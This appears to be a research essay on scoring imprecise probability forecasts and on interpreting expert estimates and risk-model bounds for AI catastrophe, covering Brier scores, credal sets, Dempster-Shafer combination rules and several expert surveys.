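The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a forecaster who estimated a 60% chance that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would lose power by the end of 2018. Her score would be 0.4² = 0.16 if he did and 0.6² = 0.36 if he didn't.

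A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief, and only by doing so. If she believes p and reports q, her expected Brier score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. If her belief is 60%, she expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting it honestly and 0.28 for reporting 80%. Under some other natural rules, honesty does not minimize the expected penalty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, she would expect 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for claiming to be certain.

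De Finetti also used the Brier score to define coherence without bets. Forecasts are incoherent if some rival forecasts would score better whatever happened. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain gets a total penalty of 0.52 whether or not it rains, while a rival who gives 50% to each gets 0.50.

### Why no rule does the same for ranges

In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed a version of the Brier score for lower and upper probabilities. In 2012 they proved that no scoring rule for such bounds can be strictly proper if the score is a single number that changes continuously with the forecast.

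For example, suppose a forecaster's range for rain is 20–60%, and the rule averages the Brier scores of the two ends. Her penalty is ½(0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.40 if it rains and ½(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.20 if it doesn't. Reporting exactly 40% would lower both penalties, to 0.36 and 0.16, so she has no reason to give her range.

The organisers could reduce the penalties for this range to 0.30 and 0.10. But then someone who believes the chance of rain is exactly 40% would do better by pretending to be unsure. Her expected penalty is 0.24 if she reports 40%, and 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.18 if she reports the range.

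No other pair of penalties solves the problem. Let the range cost u if it rains and v if it doesn't:

- If √u + √v ≥ 1, some precise report costs no more than the range in either case.
- If √u + √v < 1, someone with a precise belief expects a lower penalty from reporting the range than from honesty.

The result also matters to philosophers who judge beliefs by their accuracy. James Joyce has argued that beliefs are rational because of how close they come to the truth, and also that they should be sets of probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these two views are incompatible. Miriam Schoenfield similarly concluded in 2017 that someone who cares only about accuracy cannot be required to have imprecise beliefs. Defenders of ranges can reply that beliefs should also reflect how much evidence supports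 them, as in the earlier comparison of a tested coin with an untested one.

### Scores tied to a decision

The simplest way around the theorem is to turn each range into a single number and score that. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) did this with the Brier score for a medical expert system. If that number is the midpoint, ranges of 40–60% and 0–100% get the same score.

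Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a range by the losses of someone who acts on it using the worst-case rule, Gamma-maximin. They assume that the chance of the event really varies within some set, as it would for a coin whose bias changed from toss to toss. A forecast's score is that person's worst expected loss over the set.

No forecast scores better than the true set on this measure, but some may score the same. Suppose the chance of a flood at the warehouse varies between 0.1% and 10%, and the owner's stock is worth €50,000. She buys the €1,000 barrier whether the forecast is the true range or exactly 5%, so the two forecasts score the same. If the barrier cost €4,000, she would still buy it given the range. But given the 5% forecast, she would decline it because she would expect to lose €2,500 without it. Her expected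 loss could then be as high as €5,000.

A forecast of exactly 10% would serve this owner as well as the range, whatever the price. But it could mislead a farmer who needs the river to flood his fields, because his worst case is a 0.1% chance of flooding. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for any forecast materially different from the true set, there is some decision for which the true set scores strictly better. This is a good argument for publishing a range when many people will use the forecast for different purposes.

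Their result has two limitations. The range describes how much the chance itself varies, and they leave open how to include the forecaster's ignorance. Even a forecast with the best possible score can understate the losses its user should expect.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, attribute the impossibility to indecision, because a forecaster with a range of beliefs often cannot say which report has the better expected score. They propose that the decision maker tell the forecaster how she will turn a range into a decision, but reveal only the probability that she will use each of several methods, to prevent manipulation.

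In a simple version, a coin toss determines whether the person using the forecast acts on its lower or upper end, and the forecaster receives the Brier score for that end. If the forecaster evaluates the lower end using her own lower probability and the upper end using her own upper probability, she does best by reporting both ends honestly.

The result depends mostly on that assumption. A report of 20–60% still gets an average penalty over the coin toss of 0.40 if it rains and 0.20 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who only wants a low penalty would still report 40%.

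### What a track record can refute

A long record can show that a forecaster's bounds are wrong, even without a strictly proper score. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a set of range forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds. If someone says "at most 5%" on 200 questions, their forecasts are calibrated if no more than 10 of the events happen.

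This definition doesn't allow for luck. If the questions are independent and each event has a probability of exactly 5%, 11 or more events will happen about 42% of the time, and 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time, or less if the probabilities are lower. Twenty events would be strong evidence against her bounds. They would be much weaker evidence if the questions were related, since a single war with a 5% chance of breaking out could cause all 20.

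Small lower bounds need more questions to test. If someone says "at least 1%" on 200 independent questions and none of the events happens, her bounds may still be right, because there is up to a 13% chance of this result even if they are. It takes about 300 questions without an event to bring that chance below 5%, consistent with the rule of three.

Errors in different groups of questions can also cancel out in the total. Suppose 100 of the 200 questions are about elections and 100 about coups, and 10 of the election events happen but no coups do. The total of 10 fits "at most 5%". But if the bound were right, 10 or more events in the election group would happen only about 3% of the time. Testers should choose such groups before they see the outcomes, because if they search through enough groups, some will look bad by chance.

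A forecaster who always says "0 to 100%" passes every test of this kind, so testers also have to consider how wide the ranges are. They could, for example, compare widths only among forecasters whose bounds have passed the tests. This would expose uninformative forecasts, but it would not be strictly proper, since a forecaster with a good record could gain by stating narrower ranges than she believes are right.

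None of these tests can score a forecast of a single catastrophe until the outcome is known. Suppose one person says the probability of a catastrophe this century is at most 5%, and another says it is exactly 20%. Neither forecast can be scored until the catastrophe happens or the century ends. Even a century without one would be only weak evidence for the first forecast over the second, because the second person thought that outcome 80% likely. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have this problem whether they are points or bounds. Testers can check the forecasters' records on other questions, but they must assume that skill on those questions carries over to catastrophes.

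### What forecasters lose by rounding

The best evidence that precise forecasts contain useful information comes from the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments on international politics funded by a US intelligence research agency. The project called the top 2% of performers each year "superforecasters". Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. They divided the probability scale into ranges, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

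| Scale | Average increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Average increase, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ranges used by US intelligence | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three equal ranges | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two equal ranges | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The largest percentage increases partly reflect how low the original scores were. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 16.7%, the midpoint of the lowest of three equal ranges, raises the score to 0.028, which is about 70 times as high but still good. The median increases for superforecasters were smaller, at 55% for three ranges and 142% for two.

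These results are a strong argument against vague categories such as "moderate confidence", but a weaker one against bounds. Friedman and colleagues think uncertainty about a probability should be represented by the midpoint of the range, which defenders of imprecise probabilities reject. The forecasters had also all given precise numbers, so the study measured what is lost when someone with a precise opinion has to use a preset category. It didn't test ranges from people who thought their evidence was too weak for a single number.

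The effect on scores also depends on which ranges are used. The intelligence scale has narrow ranges near 0 and 1, as the European Food Safety Authority's does, and using it worsened most forecasters' scores only slightly.

It is unclear how far the findings apply to rare events in the distant future. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and no question ran for several years. Within the tournament, precision helped about as much at longer horizons as at shorter ones, but that is weak evidence about forecasts for the next fifty years.

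The results for low probabilities were also mixed. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. In the published results, this was true of superforecasters, whose median Brier score got 32% worse when Friedman and colleagues rounded their forecasts below about 14% to the midpoint of that range. The same rounding made the median score for all forecasters 0.5% better, perhaps because it corrected some overconfidence.

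The Brier score is also poor at distinguishing between very small probabilities. If an event's probability is 0.1%, reporting 1% adds only about 0.00008 to the expected score, less than the 0.0001 added by reporting 51% when the probability is 50%. A logarithmic score is more sensitive to errors in small probabilities, but it gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% about an event that happens. To use it, Friedman and colleagues had to change forecasts of 0% and 100%, which made up 19% of the data, to 1% and 99%. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people can distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100.

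### Tests that regulated firms cannot game

Credal sets can also help a regulator test firms' claims when the firms have a reason to exaggerate. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator that can see only the test results of a firm's AI system. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers licences whose value depends on those results. It wants every firm that breaks the rules to expect no profit from any licence, and every firm that follows them to expect a profit from at least one.

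Suppose the rules require a failure rate below 5%. The regulator could charge €95 for a licence that is worth €100 if the system passes a randomly chosen test and nothing if it fails. A firm with a failure rate of 10% expects to lose €5, a firm with a rate of 5% expects to break even, and a firm with a rate of 1% expects to gain €4. The regulator doesn't have to ask any firm for its failure rate, because only firms that meet the requirement have a reason to buy the licence.

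Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists if and only if the rule-breaking distributions of test results form a credal set, which they define as closed and convex. The set is closed if it includes its boundary, here a failure rate of exactly 5%, and convex if any mixture of two distributions that break the rules also breaks them.

Convexity is necessary because a licence's expected value under a mixture is the average of its expected values under the distributions in the mixture. If two systems can't earn back the fee, a firm that switches between them at random can't either. Conversely, if the set of distributions that break the rules is closed and convex, for every compliant firm there is a licence worth more to that firm than to any firm that breaks the rules. The regulator can scale this licence so that rule-breakers at best recover the fee. The fee is then the licence's upper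 prevision over the distributions that break the rules.

Checklists often fail this condition. Suppose a system must be at least 80% accurate for each of two groups of users. One system is 95% accurate for the first group and 70% for the second, and another has the reverse figures. Both fail the requirement, but a firm that picks between them with equal probability for each user meets it, with 82.5% accuracy for both groups.

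If the regulator excludes such mixtures, it must also exclude an ordinary system that is 82.5% accurate for both groups, because their test results look the same. Singh and colleagues suggest either accepting this exclusion or setting a threshold for a weighted average of the two accuracies, which always meets the condition. The mixture also may not be a loophole, since both groups get the required accuracy.

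In one experiment, Singh and colleagues trained two systems to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. One system relied heavily on the background and could not earn back its fee of 15. The other relied on it less, and its licence reached the maximum value of 250. But the regulator had built its set of forbidden distributions from the first system's behaviour, so it knew in advance what kind of violation to look for.

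The guarantee covers only firms that know how their systems will perform and want to maximise expected profit. A firm that breaks the rules can still be lucky, and a system that behaves better in tests than in use would defeat the scheme. The regulator must also be able to observe failures safely in tests, so it could enforce a limit on a routine error rate but not directly on the probability of a single catastrophe.

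## What do experts' AI catastrophe probabilities say, and would belief and plausibility say more?

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from surveys. The results range from well under 1% to more than 20%, partly because the surveys cover different events.

### Four surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Participants read background material, debated each other and estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and about 3% among 29 AI experts.

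In April and May 2023, the institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" between 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. Eleven were worried experts, referred by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading and arguing about the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

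The two groups agreed more than these numbers suggest. Both gave a probability of about 90% that AI would outperform humans in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100. For a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, the median probability was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

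The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has more recent figures, from a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026. The panel considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered separately for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

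*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 experts finished all of them. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, the worst being "catastrophic". They rated only the risks they had expertise in, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

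| Survey | Event | By | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Medians of 0.38% (superforecasters) and 3% (AI experts) |
| 2023 collaboration | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | Final medians of 0.12% (sceptics) and 20% (concerned) |
| 2026 expert panel | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030 | Medians of 0.08% (slow progress) and 1% (rapid progress) |
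| 2026 expert panel | The same | 2100 | Medians of 2% (slow progress) and 10% (rapid progress) |
| 2025 Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Means of 21.5% (dangerous AI capabilities) and 21.0% (weapons and cyberattacks) |

The Delphi figures assume that nobody takes additional measures against AI risks. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, both means fell to 12%.

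The 1% and the 21.5% both refer to 2030, but they don't contradict each other. Ten percent of the world's population is about 800 million people, whereas a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe in the Delphi study even if nobody dies. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, a 62% chance. The Delphi study also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the panel reports medians.

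Adding up the probabilities of the 24 Delphi risks would also be a mistake. As Saeri and colleagues point out, they didn't ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe happens, and the risks are probably correlated. If the means were one person's probabilities, the Fréchet bounds on the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5% and 100%.

### Why the spread of answers is not a bound

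The institute recruited people for the adversarial collaboration because they disagreed, so the width of the resulting range for the probability of an existential catastrophe, 0.12% to 20%, reflects who was invited. Inviting eleven experts with more moderate views instead would have narrowed the range without any new evidence about AI, so the range is a poor summary of how likely a catastrophe is.

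The range also does not include every probability the evidence allows. Both groups were confident that AI would outperform humans by 2100. If they were wrong for the same reason, the spread of their answers would not reveal the mistake.

The Delphi study's confidence intervals are a different kind of range, showing how much the panel's mean might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. For dangerous capabilities, the interval is 16.9% to 26.4%. The experts disagreed much more than this interval suggests. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical precedent.

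Answers can also depend heavily on how a survey asks the question. In a test run alongside the 2022 tournament, members of the public estimated the total risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages, and 1 in 30 million among those who answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. The test didn't involve experts, but it shows that a stated probability may be a poor measure of a person's beliefs when the event is unfamiliar.

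### Three ways to combine ranges

Suppose that a sceptic gives a range of 0.01–2% for some catastrophe and a worried expert gives 1–40%. An analyst could combine their ranges in three ways:

| Method | Combined range | When it is sure to contain the correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope: from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end | 0.01–40% | At least one expert's range contains it |
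| Average: the mean of the lower ends and the mean of the upper ends | 0.5–21% | Both ranges contain it |
| Intersection: only the values both experts allow | 1–2% | Both ranges contain it |

The envelope requires the weakest assumption, but it can only widen as more experts join, and one extreme answer can make it useless. The intersection can only narrow as experts are added, and if it becomes empty, at least one of them must be wrong. The final medians of 0.12% and 20%, treated as exact probabilities, have an empty intersection.

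Averaging always gives an answer and limits the influence of any one expert, which may be why the climate researchers who studied tipping points used it. But the averaged range can exclude the correct probability even when one expert's range includes it. This happens here if the correct figure is 0.3%, which falls within the sceptic's range but outside the average.

The average also depends on the method used. The ordinary mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together, gives about 1.7%. A dispute about whether experts had been overestimating AI risk centred on which of these methods to use.

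### Does uncertainty make the risk smaller?

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a charitable fund's contest, argues that the usual estimates are too high because they ignore uncertainty about their inputs. It uses a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe happens only if six steps all occur. In a survey for the essay, 42 people interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps had occurred. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI.

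The author then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and the geometric mean of all the results was 1.6%. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

A smaller example shows why the results change so much. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is either 10% or 90%. All four combinations are equally likely, so the risk is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median and the geometric mean are both 9%. The ordinary mean is 25%, the same as if we ignored the uncertainty and used 50% for each step. Most of the results are below 25% because the product is high only when both probabilities are high.

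Critics objected that, as with any second layer of probability, only the mean matters for the price of a bet. In the example, someone who kept selling €1 tickets on a catastrophe for 9 cents would lose money. The mean in the essay's simulations was also several times higher than 1.6% (the author puts it at perhaps 15%), so the simulations don't show that the overall probability of catastrophe is 1.6%.

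The author's better argument is that the distribution can guide research. Someone who could find out whether the risk in the example was 1% or 81% might take very different precautions in the two cases, and a mean of 25% would hide this. But the argument depends on the simulated results being real possibilities. Each result combines answers from up to six people, and a low answer may only show that one respondent was optimistic, which doesn't mean the world has a corresponding chance of being safe.

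The simulation also draws each answer independently, and the essay calls the method "incredibly brittle" if the steps are correlated. In the two-step example, if the same unknown fact makes both probabilities 10% or both 90%, the risk is either 1% or 81%. If those two cases are equally likely, the mean risk rises from 25% to 41%. Uncertainty about the inputs therefore leaves the mean unchanged only if the inputs are independent. Someone with no basis for weighting the two cases could say only that the risk was between 1% and 81%.

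### Lohn's triplets

Lohn thinks the trouble starts with asking experts for a single probability, since their answer mixes the evidence for a catastrophe with the evidence against it and hides how much they don't know. He proposes three numbers that add up to 1:

- C, the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen
- N, her certainty that it will not
- I, her ignorance

He writes them as [C, N, I]. The belief in a catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is 1 − N, which equals C + I. An expert whose triplet is [0.1, 0.3, 0.6] has a belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.7.

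The idea comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Lohn illustrates this with a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony gives a weight of 0.8 to "guilty". The other 0.2 represents ignorance, and it goes to "guilty or innocent" rather than to "innocent" because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man.

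Policymakers would need to ask experts only two more questions, how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Without those answers, a stated probability of 20% could mean [0.2, 0, 0.8], with no evidence against a catastrophe, or [0.2, 0.8, 0], with no ignorance. An analyst who trusts the expert only 30% can multiply C and N, the evidence for and against, by 0.3 and move the rest to ignorance, which turns the second triplet into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

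### Combining two experts

Lohn imagines that one expert is 15% confident in a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. To combine them, he multiplies every part of one triplet by every part of the other. If neither expert has any ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and there are four products:

- Both support a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
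- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

If the experts do have some ignorance, one expert's ignorance is compatible with whatever the other supports. With [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], for example, the only part that doesn't support a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, where both are ignorant. The combined belief is therefore 0.32. The results for Lohn's three treatments of the remaining 85% and 80% are:

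| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

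The same two answers, 15% and 20%, can thus produce a belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. But the table supports his argument for asking more questions, because most of the variation comes from what the experts meant by the remainder, which they could have told the analyst.

The result of 0.042 is less reasonable than it looks. It is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats any probability below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe. Suppose both experts started at 1%, and separate pieces of evidence persuaded one to move up to 15% and the other to 20%. Under Bayes' rule, someone who also started at 1% and learned both pieces of evidence should end up at about 81%. An analyst has to know the experts' starting probabilities to combine their estimates this way.

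### From a triplet back to a probability

Lohn converts a triplet to a probability with the formula p = C/(C + N), which ignores I. He uses it to show that the concerned group's initial 25% could correspond to very different states of knowledge, such as [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. But other ways of reading these triplets give other answers:

| Reading | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
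|---|---|---|
| Lohn's formula | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ignorance split equally between C and N | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| Credal set | 0.25 | 0.001–0.997 |

Lohn's formula assumes that the missing evidence would resemble the evidence so far, which is a bold assumption with only 0.4% of the evidence. Lohn adds that ignorance acts like a uniform prior, but this doesn't support the formula. Combining the second triplet with a uniform prior of [0.5, 0.5, 0] under Dempster's rule gives a probability of about 0.50, while the formula gives 0.25.

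The choice affects Lohn's suggestion that the two groups in the adversarial collaboration might have had the same belief in a catastrophe. With [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group, his formula gives 0.1% and 25%. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. But if ignorance is split equally, the same triplets give about 25% and 50%, which no longer explains the 250-fold difference between the groups' answers.

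Lohn doesn't claim that these were the groups' real triplets, and the reasons the groups gave suggest they weren't. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group argued that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics expected the world to change slowly. As Lohn recognises, this suggests a high C for the concerned group and a high N for the sceptics. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, so the groups might also have treated ignorance differently.

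### When belief and plausibility are not bounds

A single expert's triplet can be read as a probability range from C to 1 − N. Lohn warns that this reading can fail after an analyst combines conflicting evidence, but it can also fail when the evidence doesn't conflict. The triplets [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8] correspond to "at least 15%" and "at least 20%". A probability of 25% satisfies both, but combining the triplets gives a belief of 0.32, which excludes it. If both experts' bounds are correct, we can conclude only that the probability is at least 20%.

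The higher number makes sense only as the combined strength of two separate arguments. If one argument has a 15% chance of proving that a catastrophe will happen and an independent argument has a 20% chance, there is a 32% chance that at least one of them proves it.

AI experts often read the same papers and talk to each other. If ten of them each report [0.2, 0, 0.8], Dempster's and Yager's rules both give a combined belief of 0.89. But if all ten are relying on the same paper, the combined belief should still be 0.2. Both rules require independent evidence, which none of the four surveys collected. The tournament gave participants the same background information, and the Delphi experts saw each other's reasons between rounds.

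For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling. With two experts, this means taking the square root of the product of their C values, doing the same for N and I, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Pooling ten identical triplets gives the same triplet. Pooling [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between them.

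The method fails when triplets contain zeros. Suppose the expert who is 15% confident assigns the rest to ignorance, and the one who is 20% confident assigns the rest to no catastrophe. Their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The products for N and I are both zero because each includes a zero from one of the triplets. Rescaling then gives [1, 0, 0], which represents certainty that a catastrophe will happen, even though both experts doubt it.

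**Zadeh's paradox.** The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a similar problem with Dempster's rule. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so after Dempster's rule discards the conflict, the combined belief in a tumour is 100%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the result would be almost complete ignorance.

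Defenders of Dempster's rule can reply that the doctors should not have ruled out each other's diagnoses entirely. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable, the belief in a tumour falls to about 1%, and meningitis and concussion get about 47% each. This is a good reply in the doctors' case, but it means the analyst's judgement of the experts' reliability can matter more than anything the experts say.

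**Pearl's critique.** Lohn quotes Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of the theory, who in 1990 praised belief functions as a rich language for describing evidence. But Pearl also argued that the theory's methods for updating beliefs can produce results that can't support rational decisions, and that simpler likelihood-based methods compete well with its rules for combining evidence. A belief of 0.2 is the chance that the evidence proves a claim, but a decision-maker weighing possible losses needs the chance that the claim is true, which may be much higher.

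Lohn replies that the main purpose is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, not to measure it more accurately. He thinks experts might be worse at judging belief and plausibility than probability because they have had less practice, though they could also be better.

The two additional questions don't require any of the combination rules, because an analyst could publish each expert's C and N as given. Interpreting the numbers is harder. The climate experts who gave lower and upper probabilities for tipping points could interpret them as prices at which they would bet. Answers to "How strong is the evidence?" have no such interpretation, so two experts with the same opinion of the evidence could answer 0.001 and 0.2.

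## Which bounds can AI risk models and safety tests support?

Risk models and safety tests could give a probability range a firmer basis than an expert's opinion of how strong the evidence is, because other people can check them. But they support lower bounds more easily than upper bounds. A lower bound on the probability of an AI catastrophe needs only one well-understood way it could happen, while an upper bound has to cover every way.

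### One pathway or all of them

Suppose analysts have modelled three pathways to a catastrophe and bounded the probability of each:

| Pathway | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| AI-assisted biological attack | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Loss of control over an AI system | 0 | 0.005 |

The catastrophe is at least as probable as any one of its pathways, so its probability is at least 0.002. This bound holds whatever is true of the other pathways, including any that nobody has thought of.

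By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the three pathways leads to a catastrophe is at most 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.035. To get an upper bound on the total probability of a catastrophe, the analysts must add a bound for all the pathways they haven't modelled. If they can defend a figure of 0.03 for those, the total is at most 0.065. If they can't defend any figure below 1, the upper bound is 1, and further research on the three modelled pathways will not reduce it.

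For a single pathway, an upper bound is easier to get than a lower bound because it requires a limit on the probability of only one step, as in the example of the pumping station flooding. If the probability that an attacker gets useful help from an AI system is at most 2%, the probability of the pathway that depends on that help is also at most 2%. A lower bound for the pathway requires a lower bound for every step, given that the earlier steps have happened. If the lower bound for any step is zero, the lower bound for the pathway is also zero.

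Lower bounds on the probability of AI catastrophe are therefore not easy to get either. Analysts may have good evidence that an AI system can take an early step toward catastrophe, but they have no record of completed catastrophes from which to bound the probability of the later steps.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these figures assume that the analysts' reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of a catastrophe given that the argument behind it is correct. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

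P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the calculated risk in a report is one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the report's argument is flawed. If we know nothing about the risk when the argument is flawed, P(X given not-A), it could be as high as 1. The upper bound on the overall risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01, or about 1%, which is 10,000 times the reported figure.

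A 1% chance of the same flaw hardly affects a lower bound. If a sound argument would put the probability at 0.002 or more, the bound falls to 0.002 × 0.99 = 0.00198.

The upper bound can be much lower if we can also limit P(X given not-A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In the example, if that probability is at most one in 1,000, the upper bound falls from 1% to about 11 in a million. Ord and colleagues give a similar example in which a reported risk of one in a billion rises to just over one in a million. They concede that P(X given not-A) is usually the hardest term to estimate.

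They have better evidence about how often arguments are flawed. One statistical model they cite estimates that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction usually requires an obvious and serious flaw, so they treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. Longer arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, needed about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

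That analysis was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their bound was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. So a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and it is very pessimistic to assume that a flaw makes catastrophe certain. But an analyst who assumes a lower probability needs a reason that doesn't depend on the flawed argument.

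When the reported risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues give this reply to the possible objection that a flaw might just as easily mean the risk is lower than reported. They answer the complaint that any argument could be flawed by pointing out that a separate argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that all the arguments fail. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. If the same mistaken premise could undermine both, that chance could be as high as 1%.

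This correction matters most when a developer claims that a risk is tiny. Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are far above one in a million, so it changes them less. For example, an upper bound of 10% rises to 10.9% if the argument behind it has a 1% chance of being flawed. A missing pathway is a flaw in the argument that the list was complete, so analysts should avoid counting it twice.

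### How current AI risk models work

The method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from scenarios that specify who attacks what, and how. Analysts break each scenario into the number of attempts, the probability of completing each step and the size of the resulting harm. They then proceed as follows:

1. They estimate each quantity for a world with little or no use of AI, from historical data and expert review.
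2. They choose indicators of what AI systems can do, such as scores on hacking benchmarks.
3. Experts judge how a given score would change each quantity in the scenario.
4. The analysts fit probability distributions to these judgements and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which produces a distribution of possible harm.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Nine cybersecurity experts used the Delphi method to estimate the effects of AI for one scenario. For the other scenarios, language models produced the estimates, and one expert checked them for implausible values.

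The simulation can produce an interval for annual damage, whose ends are percentiles of a precise distribution, not lower and upper probabilities. These percentiles depend on which distribution shapes the analysts fitted and how the analysts combined the experts' answers. The interval covers only the scenarios in the model.

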